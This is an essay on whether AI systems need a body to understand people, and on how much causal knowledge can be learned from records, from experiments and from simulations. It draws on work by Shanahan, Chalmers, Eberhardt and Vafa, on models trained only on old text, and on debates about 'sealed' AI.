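The argument from feeling also requires much more than a body, because a machine that has to feel what people feel needs something close to a human body and a human social life. Fatigue depends on muscles and sleep, while embarrassment depends on having people whose opinion matters. Someone paralysed from the neck down can still feel embarrassed. The robots that companies are building have neither a humanlike body nor a human social life. A warehouse robot has motors, joints and a low-battery warning, but these are little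 help in imagining how a nurse feels at the end of a night shift.

The last step is the claim that only a body will do. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They add that it may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. Their main reason is that every agent that people agree is intelligent has a body. They also suggest that sensors for pain and pleasure could be the basis of artificial emotions.

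The argument from examples is weak. Every agreed example of intelligence is also made of living cells, and nobody concludes from that alone that intelligence requires cells. Ma and Narayanan make the same objection. The contrast between "simulated" and "actual" doesn't help either, unless someone can say what an AI with only the simulated kind would get wrong.

Some defenders of embodiment use definitions that do not require a physical body that moves about. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied, Tan and Jaiswal include virtual environments, and Paolo and colleagues include a router that learns from the traffic on a telephone network.

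### A simulated body is enough

Here the argument runs:

1. Understanding people requires the common sense that comes from acting in a world of lasting objects and other agents.
2. A simulated world can contain both.
3. What a system learns there also holds for real people.

So a system with only a simulated body can understand people.

Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and philosophy at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, has changed his mind about parts of this question. He told Megan Welford in *Living in a virtual world* that embodiment "can be in a games world", though he was still fairly sure that a mind needs a body of some kind. He emphasised what he calls foundational common sense, a grasp of things like solidity, containers and motion that children often have before they are two. To test AI for it, his laboratory ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition set in a virtual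 world of rooms, boxes and walls. The AI had to do things like find an object hidden behind another or pull one closer with a rake.

Shanahan originally held a stronger view. In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, he describes embodiment as one of the ideas that dominated his thinking when he began to publish on consciousness in 2005. In 2016, on the podcast of the investment firm a16z, he said that ten years earlier he would have called intelligence inherently embodied, because brains exist to help animals move around a world of solid objects and everything else builds on that. He was no longer sure, and suggested that a machine might have "vicarious embodiment" by learning from the vast number of online videos of people picking things up and moving around.

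OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In *Large Language Models*, Shanahan admits that he would not have expected next-word prediction to produce a system that could pick up a new pattern from a few examples.

Since then he has turned mostly to the question of when words like "belief" suit a machine. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, imagines asking a simple chatbot whether a particular pot is full of water. The chatbot can't go and look. He thinks "belief" originally belongs to situations like this, where someone finds something out and changes what they say. The word becomes more suitable as engineers add images, then tools such as web search, and then a robot or an avatar in a 3D world. He still considers embodiment relevant. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, writes that chatbots lack "the very foundations of mind as it arises in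 biology", and lists virtual embodiment among the arrangements that might support consciousness or a self.

The pot example works better for objects than for people, because people can answer questions. A chatbot can ask Anna whether she is upset. She may lie or not know, but that is also true when a friend asks. So even a text-only chatbot can find things out about people and correct its mistakes.

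Common sense about objects matters for understanding people. To predict where the boy will look for his chocolate, a system has to know that he couldn't see the cupboard from outside. The system may not have to act to learn such things, since Shanahan's own idea of vicarious embodiment suggests that watching might be enough.

The weakest step in the argument is the one about other agents. If programmers write the characters in the simulated world, the AI learns the programmers' theory of people. If language models play the characters, as they do in user simulators, it learns secondhand what those models took from text. Either way, the simulated body adds very little to the AI's understanding of people. It would add more if real people logged in, as they do to online games. An avatar that spent years among them could annoy them, keep promises to them and lose their trust. For understanding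 people, real company seems to matter more than a real body.

A language model that is given a robot body still hasn't learned to talk as a child does, by doing things with other people. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan discusses SayCan, a robot that can help with tasks such as clearing up a spill. A language model rates how useful each possible action, such as finding a sponge, would be. A separate module rates how feasible each action is in the current scene, and the robot picks the action with the best combined rating. SayCan has a real arm in a real room, but its language model learned only from text, before anyone connected it to a robot.

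### No body is needed

The opposite case, applied to people, looks like this:

1. Thought does not require senses or a body.
2. Words about people can get their meaning in some other way than through one's own body.
3. What a system cannot feel, it can learn about from those who can.

So a system without a body can understand people.

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, defends the first of these claims in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described an earlier version of the idea, a floating man who comes into existence fully formed in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists. Chalmers suggests starting with a being that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely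 many prime numbers.

A pure thinker, a being that can think but has no senses, seems conceivable. Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and he looks for such reasons in theories that tie thought to the senses, the surroundings or the body. Each theory has a weak form, on which some thoughts depend on these things, and a strong form, on which all thoughts do. The weak forms are plausible, since the concept of red may well consist partly of what red looks like. But only the strong forms would rule out a pure thinker, and it is hard to believe that the concept of two depends on the senses in the same way.

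Someone could reply that thinking has a hidden nature, as water turned out to be H₂O, and that this nature involves the senses. The pure thinker would then only be doing something similar to thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He answers that a schminking machine would be on a par with a thinking person. The battery company would be satisfied with a correct sales forecast even if its AI produced it by schminking.

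Chalmers describes his case as a brisk overview rather than a decisive argument, and many philosophers reject its step from "conceivable" to "possible". Even if the argument works, he grants limits that matter for understanding people. A pure thinker could have the concepts *judge* and *decide*, so it might understand a chess player's hesitation quite well. But it could not fully have the concepts *red*, *loud* or *painful*, so it might hardly understand a toothache. Arguably, it could not fully have *walking*, *dancing* or *singing* either.

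Chalmers then imagines that the pure thinker can also read and write. This "thinker/talker", his closest parallel to a language model, can now think about particular people and things, such as Barack Obama and water. It still only partly understands *red* and *painful*, and it gets that partial understanding from the people who use the words.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the meanings of a machine's symbols could belong to the machine itself, instead of depending on the people who interpret them. He compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

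Harnad's problem resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. But Searle's view doesn't support the idea that a body would supply the missing understanding. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts that he thought the whole system would still not understand Chinese if one added cameras and microphones. Harnad was more hopeful. Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad criticized only AI that works by manipulating symbols, whereas Searle's criticism also covered neural networks.

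Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of words to the senses and defining other words by combining them. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", even if it has never seen one. Similarly, a system that can recognise faces and the colour red could partly learn "blush". It is harder to say which basic words a system needs to understand people, and if they include "pain" and "fear", a camera won't connect those words to the feelings they describe.

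The best reply is that language is already a causal link to the world. The word "Obama" reaches a language model through a chain of speakers and writers that began with Obama himself, and Chalmers argues that this is enough for the model to refer to him, if it can refer to anything. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan calls such grounding indirect and parasitic on the people who wrote the text. That is accurate, but everyone's knowledge of Napoleon is now parasitic in the same way. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) goes further, arguing that symbols may get their meaning from other symbols. This is harder to accept because it resembles the problem of a dictionary that defines words only by other words, although a library contains far more structure than a dictionary. The causal reply works very well for names but less well for "painful", because a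 chain of speakers can fix what the word refers to without passing on the feeling.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, gave the best-known version of the grounding worry for language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict the replies so well that it cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, it can send a compliment, but it cannot build one or say how it works. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks what she can do with some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it has never been able to connect the words "bear" and "stick" to anything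 in the world.

Bender and Koller concluded from the story that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. But the octopus had read only two people's letters. If it had also read everything ever published about bears, sticks and wounds, it could probably give decent advice. GPT-2, an early language model, produced nonsense when Bender and Koller tried the bear question on it, but current models handle such questions easily. Bender and Koller also concluded that the octopus doesn't know what its messages mean, since meaning connects words to something outside language that a speaker intends to convey. Test scores can't refute this second conclusion, but it also can't be used to predict what the octopus will get wrong.

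The octopus does best with the woman at the other end of the cable, because the cable carries a fair amount of information about her. It has studied her moods and habits for a long time and knows what cheers her up. It does worst with coconuts and bears, about which the cable carries almost no information.

Ma and Narayanan agree that grounding is necessary but argue that it doesn't require a body. They define intelligence by four properties drawn from five published definitions. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, citing language models' success at imitating human conversation. Motivation needs it because an agent has to know which states are better, and understanding causes needs it because an agent has to act and observe the results. Learning from experience needs it for both reasons. In their view, none of this requires a physical environment. Their money-making agent gets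 its grounding from its tools and from talking to its human helper, and they also count training on people's ratings of a model's answers as grounding.

The argument is fairly convincing for intelligence as they define it, but the definition excludes much of what is at issue here, because they treat emotion and consciousness as human properties rather than properties of intelligence. They also concede that machines have long had difficulty grasping objects, socialising and recognising emotions. They answer that an intelligent agent can do without physical intuition, or could in theory learn it from images and sound, though very inefficiently. This answers the point about grasping objects, but an agent that has to sell batteries to people still needs to socialise and recognise emotions.

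The case therefore depends on whether a system can learn from others what it cannot feel. Chalmers discusses Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she gains a new experience, but Chalmers doubts that this would let an ideal reasoner in her position answer any new questions. If the same is true of pain, a system without a body could in principle answer every question about toothache and lack only the experience of having one. However, Mary starts with all the facts, while a language model has only what people happened to write down, photograph or tell it.

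### Which facts about people a bodiless system should get wrong

If understanding people requires a body, a system without one should make mistakes mainly about bodily feelings, and more reading should not correct them. It might know that tired people are irritable and still misjudge how someone who has been awake for thirty hours would react to a small insult. Simulation theory also predicts that people who use their own feelings as a model should make mistakes when those feelings differ from the other person's. For example, someone who has just eaten should underestimate how much hunger bothers others. A bodiless system that works from learned theory has no bodily feelings of its own to mislead it, so it should do better than people on such questions.

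If a simulated body is enough for understanding people, a system that has learned only from text should make spatial mistakes about them, such as misjudging who can see what, who could have reached the cupboard, or why a man at a party moved his chair. Practice with an avatar should then remove these mistakes, even if the system reads nothing new.

If understanding people doesn't require a body, an AI's mistakes should mostly be about things people haven't recorded. It should do well on hangovers and childbirth, which people have described at length, and badly on unrecorded matters that have little to do with the body, such as who may interrupt whom in a particular office. Chalmers predicts that a text-only model and one that also processes images will do equally well on questions in text if both are powerful enough and get the same information. Ma and Narayanan would expect a system that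 only reads to have trouble identifying causes. It might not be able to tell whether handwritten notes reduce customers' complaints or whether friendlier shops, which get fewer complaints anyway, just send more notes. It would need to test this by sending some notes itself, but it could do that without a body.

The most direct test would therefore compare bodily facts that people have written about at length with social facts that they have hardly written about. Failure on the first kind, such as facts about hangovers, would suggest that the system needs a body, while failure on the second, such as facts about office life, would suggest that it needs a fuller written record. Researchers would have to control carefully for the amount of text, because people rarely write down many bodily facts either. Almost nobody describes how they lower themselves into a chair with a bad back, so a system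 that got this wrong might lack the bodily experience or just a written description of it.

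## What can be learned from records without acting

A fuller written record might not tell an AI whether handwritten notes reduce customers' complaints. The record could list every note and complaint in ten thousand shops and still fit several explanations equally well. Theorists know when this happens and how many experiments it takes to tell which explanation is right.

### Two directions, one set of data

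Let X be the number of notes that a shop sends and Y the satisfaction of its customers, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Notes may please customers. It may also be that staff with pleased customers feel more like writing to them. A simple model of each looks like this:

- Notes affect satisfaction: X varies at random with variance 1, and Y = 0.5X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.75.
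- Satisfaction affects notes: Y varies at random with variance 1, and X = 0.5Y + noise, where the noise has variance 0.75.

In the first model, Y has a variance of 0.5² × 1 + 0.75 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y, which measures how much they move together, is 0.5. The second model gives the same figures. If all the random parts follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, these figures determine everything else about the data, so the two models predict the same records however many shops there are.

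Suppose head office picks some shops at random and makes them send enough notes to reach X = 2. Satisfaction in those shops averages 1 under the first model. Under the second it averages 0, because the order has replaced whatever made the staff write before.

Friendly staff who both write notes and please customers could produce the same records, and in that case the order would again leave satisfaction at 0. To distinguish this explanation from the second model, head office would have to change satisfaction in some other way, perhaps by cutting prices in randomly chosen shops, and see whether the staff there write more notes.

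### When watching is enough

Records alone can sometimes show which way causation runs if they include a third variable. A car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. Flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated across all mornings, but they are closely related among the mornings when the car fails to start, because if the tank is full on such a morning, the battery is probably flat.

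If there are no hidden causes, two variables that are unrelated overall but become related when a third is held constant must both be causes of the third. If the third variable instead linked the other two in a causal chain, or caused them both, they would be related overall and become unrelated when it was held constant. Someone with only the breakdown records can therefore infer both causal relationships without touching the car. The method fails if the two causes also affect each other.

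Extra assumptions can also settle which of two variables causes the other. Suppose X is the roll of a die and Y is X plus a coin toss that counts as 0 or 1. For every value of X, the difference between Y and X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the odds do depend on Y, because the difference must be 0 when Y is 1 and must be 1 when Y is 7, while for any Y in between the two are equally likely. So the rule "effect equals cause plus unrelated noise" fits only with X as the cause, and someone who assumes the rule can tell from a table of results that the die came first.

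In the shops example, the rule fits in both causal directions because the noise is normal. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that observation identifies the whole causal graph if effects are linear, the noise is not normal and there are no hidden causes. But someone has to know that these conditions hold. Time order is a safer assumption, though it only rules out the later event causing the earlier one. The earlier event may not cause the later one either, as when a barometer falls before a storm.

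The AI with records from a hundred battery factories, where cells with a certain additive last longer, can get an answer if it has measured whatever else matters. Say that 50 factories are well run and 50 badly run, and that 40 of the well-run ones use the additive but only 10 of the others do. In well-run factories 80 per cent of cells last five years, with or without the additive, and in badly run ones 40 per cent do. In the raw records, 72 per cent of cells with the additive last five years, against 48 per cent of those without. The remedy is to compare like with like and then average over both kinds of factory:

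P(lasts | do(additive)) = Σ P(lasts | additive, kind) × P(kind) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The same sum for cells without the additive also gives 0.6, so the additive has no effect. The AI can work out the effect of this intervention without carrying it out, but only if the records show how well each factory was run and omit no other common cause.

### How few experiments can be enough

When such clues run out, a few experiments can be enough to settle the rest, under certain assumptions. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) proved in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough to find the whole causal graph of N variables. They assume that the variables have no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that the researcher can randomise any number of them at once. In the worst case, when every variable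 is linked to every other, no smaller number is enough.

The proof looks at what an experiment shows about a single pair, A and B:

- If the researcher randomises A and leaves B alone, and the two remain related whatever other variables she holds fixed, then A directly affects B. If they don't, either B affects A or there is no direct link.
- If she leaves both alone, she learns whether there is a direct link but not, in the worst case, its direction.
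- If she randomises both, she learns nothing about the pair.

Every pair needs the first kind of test, plus either the second kind or another of the first kind with the roles swapped. The trick is to test many pairs at once. The researcher randomises half of the variables, which tests every pair with one member in each half. She then splits both halves in two and randomises one part of each, and so on until every pair has ended up on opposite sides of some split. For eight variables, A to H, the plan looks like this:

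| Experiment | Randomise | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H |
| 2 | A, B, E, F | C, D, G, H |
| 3 | A, C, E, G | B, D, F, H |
| 4 | nothing | all eight |

The fourth experiment is plain observation, included because the first three all randomise A. If experiment 3 shows no effect of A on B, the researcher still can't tell whether B affects A, because randomising A would hide any such effect.

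Two experiments could not have replaced the first three. Each variable could be randomised in both experiments, only the first, only the second, or neither. With only these four options for eight variables, at least two variables would be treated identically, and there would be no way to tell which of them affects the other.

A researcher who randomises one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments for N variables, so eight variables take seven experiments instead of four. For 1,000 variables she needs 999 experiments, compared with ten if she can randomise about half of the variables each time. A million variables would take 20 with this second method. She needs more experiments if she can randomise only a limited number of variables together. With 1,024 variables and at most 16 randomised at once, Eberhardt and colleagues' bound is 191 experiments.

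If the sealed AI's records contain only observations, then in the worst case no amount of intelligence can make up for the missing experiments. But very few experiments may be missing, and because the halving plan doesn't depend on earlier results, a laboratory could run all ten at the same time.

The count leaves out a lot of work. Each "experiment" can require many test cells, as many as it takes to measure every relationship exactly, and the researcher must be able to set hundreds of variables independently, which hardly anyone can do in a real battery. Batteries also have feedback, since heat speeds up reactions that release more heat.

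*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) relaxes some of the earlier assumptions. It allows hidden causes, and the researcher intervenes on single variables chosen at random. It requires only that setting a variable noticeably shifts everything downstream of it and nothing else. Error is the share of true arrows whose direction the researcher fails to recover. In random graphs with many arrows, this share shrinks towards zero as variables are added. In sparse graphs, where each variable has only a few arrows, the average error may not shrink, but it becomes more predictable. Hidden causes are thus less of an obstacle to someone who can experiment than to someone who can only read, although the number of experiments in this scheme grows in proportion to the number of variables.

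### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The theorem sets out which experiments the data must include, but anyone can have run them, so published battery experiments count. If those experiments leave a question open, it matters whether an AI could have learned how to experiment just by reading.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a small artificial world of five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The researchers trained a neural network only to imitate recordings of this expert, so it never tried any interventions itself during training.

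In all the training graphs, D had no effect on E, direct or indirect, though the two could be correlated through other variables. At test time the researchers let the network act in graphs where D was the best way to raise E. The network set each variable, detected D's effect on E, which it had never seen in training, and used it. It earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were also closer to the expert's than to those of four simpler rules, including one that repeated whichever earlier action had given the highest value and two that relied on correlations.

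In a version of the task with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to test only those five, even in combinations it had never seen, so it did not depend on a fixed routine of testing everything. In a harder visual task, Lampinen and colleagues used recordings in which two possible explanations always fit equally well. Networks that also learned to predict explanations in words could still work out the right one. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the settings that training adjusts), was trained only to predict text. It extended an experimental strategy to new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations in its prompt.

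But the network had to intervene at test time, and it failed when it could only observe. It had learned from the recordings how to use interventions to work out a graph, but it still had to intervene in each new one. The worlds were also very simple, and the expert demonstrated a method guaranteed to work, whereas a battery researcher rarely has a list of the five variables that matter.

GPT-5's protein experiments suggest that the skill carries over to real laboratories. But developers also train such models by trial and error, so the experiments don't cleanly replicate the 2023 result.

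### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Even when records contain the answer, a system can learn to predict them very well without finding it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and tides. The researchers asked whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would get from predictions like Kepler's to an explanation like Newton's.

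Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for systems it had not seen were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using one per cent of the true forces in our solar system as examples. If the network had found Newton's law, it should have needed few examples, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong.

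In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas for the network's forces. None was close to Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison network that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

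The comparison is not entirely fair, because the comparison network received the planet's mass directly, while the orbits contained very little information about it. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, for the same reason that heavy and light stones fall together, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. But the lack of information about mass can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all, even though the network was given the positions.

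Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. When they trained move-predicting networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. The networks had learned as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

This doesn't mean the law was missing from the data. Newton worked from other people's observations of the planets, and in 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues used a network with the laws of motion built in to recover his law of gravitation from orbital data. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the trouble lay at least partly in how the 2025 network was set up.

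The original network had sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and it started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added small errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. With these changes and a memory of 100 positions, the network came to represent the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, describing the orbit by its shape as Kepler had.

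To get a Newton, they cut the memory to two positions. The reason is visible in the standard formula for stepping an orbit forward by a short time Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt².

A network with a two-step memory already has everything on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, so it has to compute the sun's pull to predict well. A simple readout of its internal activity matched the true force almost exactly (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match), compared with about 0.9 for the network with the long memory.

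Limiting the memory to two steps is a large hint, though Liu and colleagues present it as a small and general one. Someone who sets that limit already knows that two steps are enough, which was part of Newton's discovery. The researchers also had to know to look for force inside the network, and every sun in their simulation had the same mass. The network with the long memory made better predictions, so a developer who judged the networks by their forecasts would have discarded the Newtonian one.

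When a spacecraft fires its engine, it leaves its elliptical orbit. A system that computes forces can predict the new path by adding the engine's thrust, but one that only extends curves needs data from enough of the new path first. Technology consists largely of interventions like this, so excellent forecasts of how existing battery cells age might still not help a designer with a cell that nobody has built.

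### The Einstein test and models that stop in the past

Researchers can directly test whether an AI could make a discovery from records by withholding a known discovery from its training data and seeing whether the AI arrives at it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The "Einstein test" of 2026 checks whether an AI can match a past scientific breakthrough from earlier records. A committee picks the breakthrough without telling the AI's developers and assembles what people knew beforehand. The testers explain the problem that scientists of the time faced, taking care not to hint at the solution. The AI passes if its theory is formally equivalent to or better than the historical one.

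The procedure gives the AI more than records. A team of experts acts as its research assistants and supplies the result of any experiment that was possible at the time. The AI may also propose its own experiments, which the team must carry out. Passing would show that an AI can use a laboratory through other people. A test of what an AI can learn from records alone would have to exclude the assistants.

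In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses general relativity to illustrate what language models can't do. It is an unusual example, because Einstein did no experiments for the theory himself. Zahavy argues that there were too few data for anyone to infer the theory as a pattern in them, and that Einstein could not have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. In Zahavy's view, Einstein needed a "jump" from experience to a new hypothesis. Zahavy thinks a language model could probably do the deductions that follow but is structurally unable to make the jump, and suggests that models of a physically consistent world could supply it.

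The history supports only part of this. It shows that the theory did not follow from the data alone, which is also true of the AI that watches an apple fall. But it doesn't rule out that a system trained on text could guess the theory and then check it against the known drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein's case suggests that a good enough reader can sometimes make a lot of progress without new measurements, though astronomers still had to photograph an eclipse in 1919 to test his prediction about starlight.

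Several groups have now trained language models only on old text, which would make such a test possible. The largest in a comparison from June 2026 is Talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, all of which was out of copyright in the United States. In *Introducing talkie*, they suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computing machine Turing described in 1936.

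Their tests so far have been more modest. They gave models trained on the old text some short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. Given a hundred attempts per problem, the models solved a few, and larger models solved more. All the correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best one, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. That takes some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but it is much simpler than inventing a computer.

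Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens and compared it with others, including GPT-1900, from Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis. They asked each model about 1,744 historical events from before and after its cutoff, the date at which its training text is supposed to end:

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events explained with the right year | Later events it could say something correct about |
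|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The last column measures leakage, meaning later knowledge that has slipped into the training text. The figures are low, but a leak shows up only if the model can recall what it has read. TimeCapsuleLLM has a perfect score for leakage, but it can't date a single event from its own period. Talkie recalls the most and also shows the most leakage.

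Luo and colleagues traced two of their own leaks, the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that began before 1913. The library catalogue dated each journal by its first issue, so the filter let later volumes through. Talkie's output named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and included some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern editors' introductions to old books can cause the same problem, as can modern software for reading scanned pages, which sometimes inserts present-day facts. Older software avoids this but makes so many errors that, for the same computing power, a model learns only 30 per cent as well from its output as from human transcriptions.

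A leak of under one per cent might be tolerable for most historical research, but in the Einstein test a single physics lecture from 1920 in a mislabelled journal could reveal the answer.

Developers also check a model's cutoff by measuring its "surprise" at events, meaning how low a probability it gives to descriptions of them. Talkie's surprise rises for events after 1930, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which concerns a model of classical Chinese that stops at 1840, shows that such a rise does not prove that the training text stopped at the cutoff. Surprise also rose for events after 1840 in other models of old text, whether or not their training text stopped there. One of them showed a nine per cent rise even though its training collection contained the work used in the test. Descriptions of later events may use a style or names that are harder for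 such models to predict.

The old-text models are therefore weak evidence so far about whether records are enough. If one fails to discover relativity, the most likely reason is that it is small and was trained on badly scanned pages, and if one succeeds, critics will check whether later text leaked into its training data. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. With that much text, a failure would be more informative, but leaks would be harder to rule out.

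### Forecasting what nobody can steer

An AI can learn to forecast hurricanes well from records alone. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In the first part of the 2026 season, up to 6 September, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30 per cent better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, according to Michael Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*.

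Like the barometer diary, the weather model's records are a sound basis for forecasts, even though the model has never intervened in the weather. Nobody is going to deliberately change the air pressure over the Atlantic, so the correlations in the records will hold for as long as the atmosphere behaves as it did when they were made.

Records are no longer enough when somebody wants to weaken a hurricane. In Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1983, American researchers flew into hurricanes and dropped silver iodide to try to disturb the ring of clouds around the eye. After they seeded Hurricane Debbie in 1969, its winds fell by about 30 per cent. Later observations showed that hurricanes often go through the same changes without seeding. The researchers had seeded only a handful of storms, far too few to distinguish the effect of seeding from natural changes.

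## How much of the real world a simulation can teach

A researcher can simulate as many hurricanes as she wants, seed one with silver iodide, and compare it with an identical unseeded copy to see whether seeding weakens the storm. But silver iodide works by freezing supercooled water, which stays liquid below 0 °C, and researchers eventually found that hurricanes contain very little of it. If the programmers had assumed that hurricanes contain a lot, the simulated storms might have weakened every time they were seeded.

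### Whose rules a sealed AI discovers

The sealed battery designer can experiment as freely as the researcher with her simulated storms. It can put an additive into one simulated cell and leave it out of an identical one, which avoids the confounding it would face if it could only read records. But its experiments can only teach it the simulator's rules, which match the real world only where the programmers already knew how the real world works.

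A post by titotal shows pictures of a falling apple and some grass, and invites readers to imagine how a superintelligence might derive general relativity from them. Near the end, titotal admits that both pictures are computer-generated, and that the code that produced them contained neither Newton's law of gravitation nor Einstein's. Someone who animates a falling apple puts in only the physics that the animation needs, which can be one line of code that adds a fixed amount to the apple's downward speed in each frame. A perfect reasoner could recover that line from the animation, but it would learn nothing about tides or satellites.

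Information theory has an exact version of the argument. Let W be a fact about the real world, such as how fast a certain electrolyte breaks down. Let P be the simulator's program and E everything the AI experiences inside it. The real electrolyte can affect the AI's experience only by way of what the programmers wrote, so

I(W; E) ≤ I(W; P),

where I(W; E) is the average number of bits that E reveals about W. This is the data-processing inequality. If nobody has measured the rate and the programmers made up a number, the right-hand side is zero, and a billion simulated years of battery tests won't raise the left-hand side. The same limit applies to simulated customers.

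People who discuss isolating AI as a safety measure have debated a proposal to train an AI only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like creatures made of organosilicon had built it and atoms obeyed Niels Bohr's 1913 model. In that model, electrons circle the nucleus on fixed orbits. It works very well for hydrogen. For helium, with two electrons on opposite sides of one orbit, it gives 28.9 electronvolts as the energy needed to remove an electron, while the measured value is 24.6. An AI that could experiment only in the octopuses' universe would get 28.9 however precisely it measured, so its experiments would not reveal the real value.

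A critic of the proposal thought that such an AI could help with only a few extremely narrow parts of improving our chip factories. To make faster processors, an AI has to know in detail how present factories work, which tools are for sale and what customers want from a processor. An unsealed AI could also design the new factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Even teaching the sealed AI about the human economy would break the seal, because a chemical industry would look quite different if atoms obeyed Bohr's model. The other side accepted that this might be a big problem but wanted to test how much a sealed AI could do.

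The critic seems right about the factory, but the narrow parts could be very valuable. For example, finding the shortest way to connect a billion components without crossing wires is a geometry problem, so a better method would work in both the octopuses' universe and ours.

### Known laws with unknown consequences

The data-processing inequality limits information but doesn't account for the work of extracting it. The programmers who wrote Go simulators knew all the rules, which fit on a page, but programs that practised in them found strong moves that professionals had never considered. Similarly, in 1993 Cristopher Moore used a computer to find that three equal masses can follow one another around a figure of eight. Newton's laws had implied this for three centuries, but no one had noticed.

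So if the programmers put the right laws into the simulator, a sealed AI can discover things that they don't know. Chemistry is the best case for this, because physicists have had the basic equation since 1926. Erwin Schrödinger's equation for a molecule at rest is

Hψ = Eψ.

H stands for the kinetic energy of the electrons and the electrical forces among electrons and nuclei. The wave function ψ describes all the electrons together, and E is the molecule's energy. A chemist who knows how E changes as the atoms move can work out which bonds form and how fast a reaction runs.

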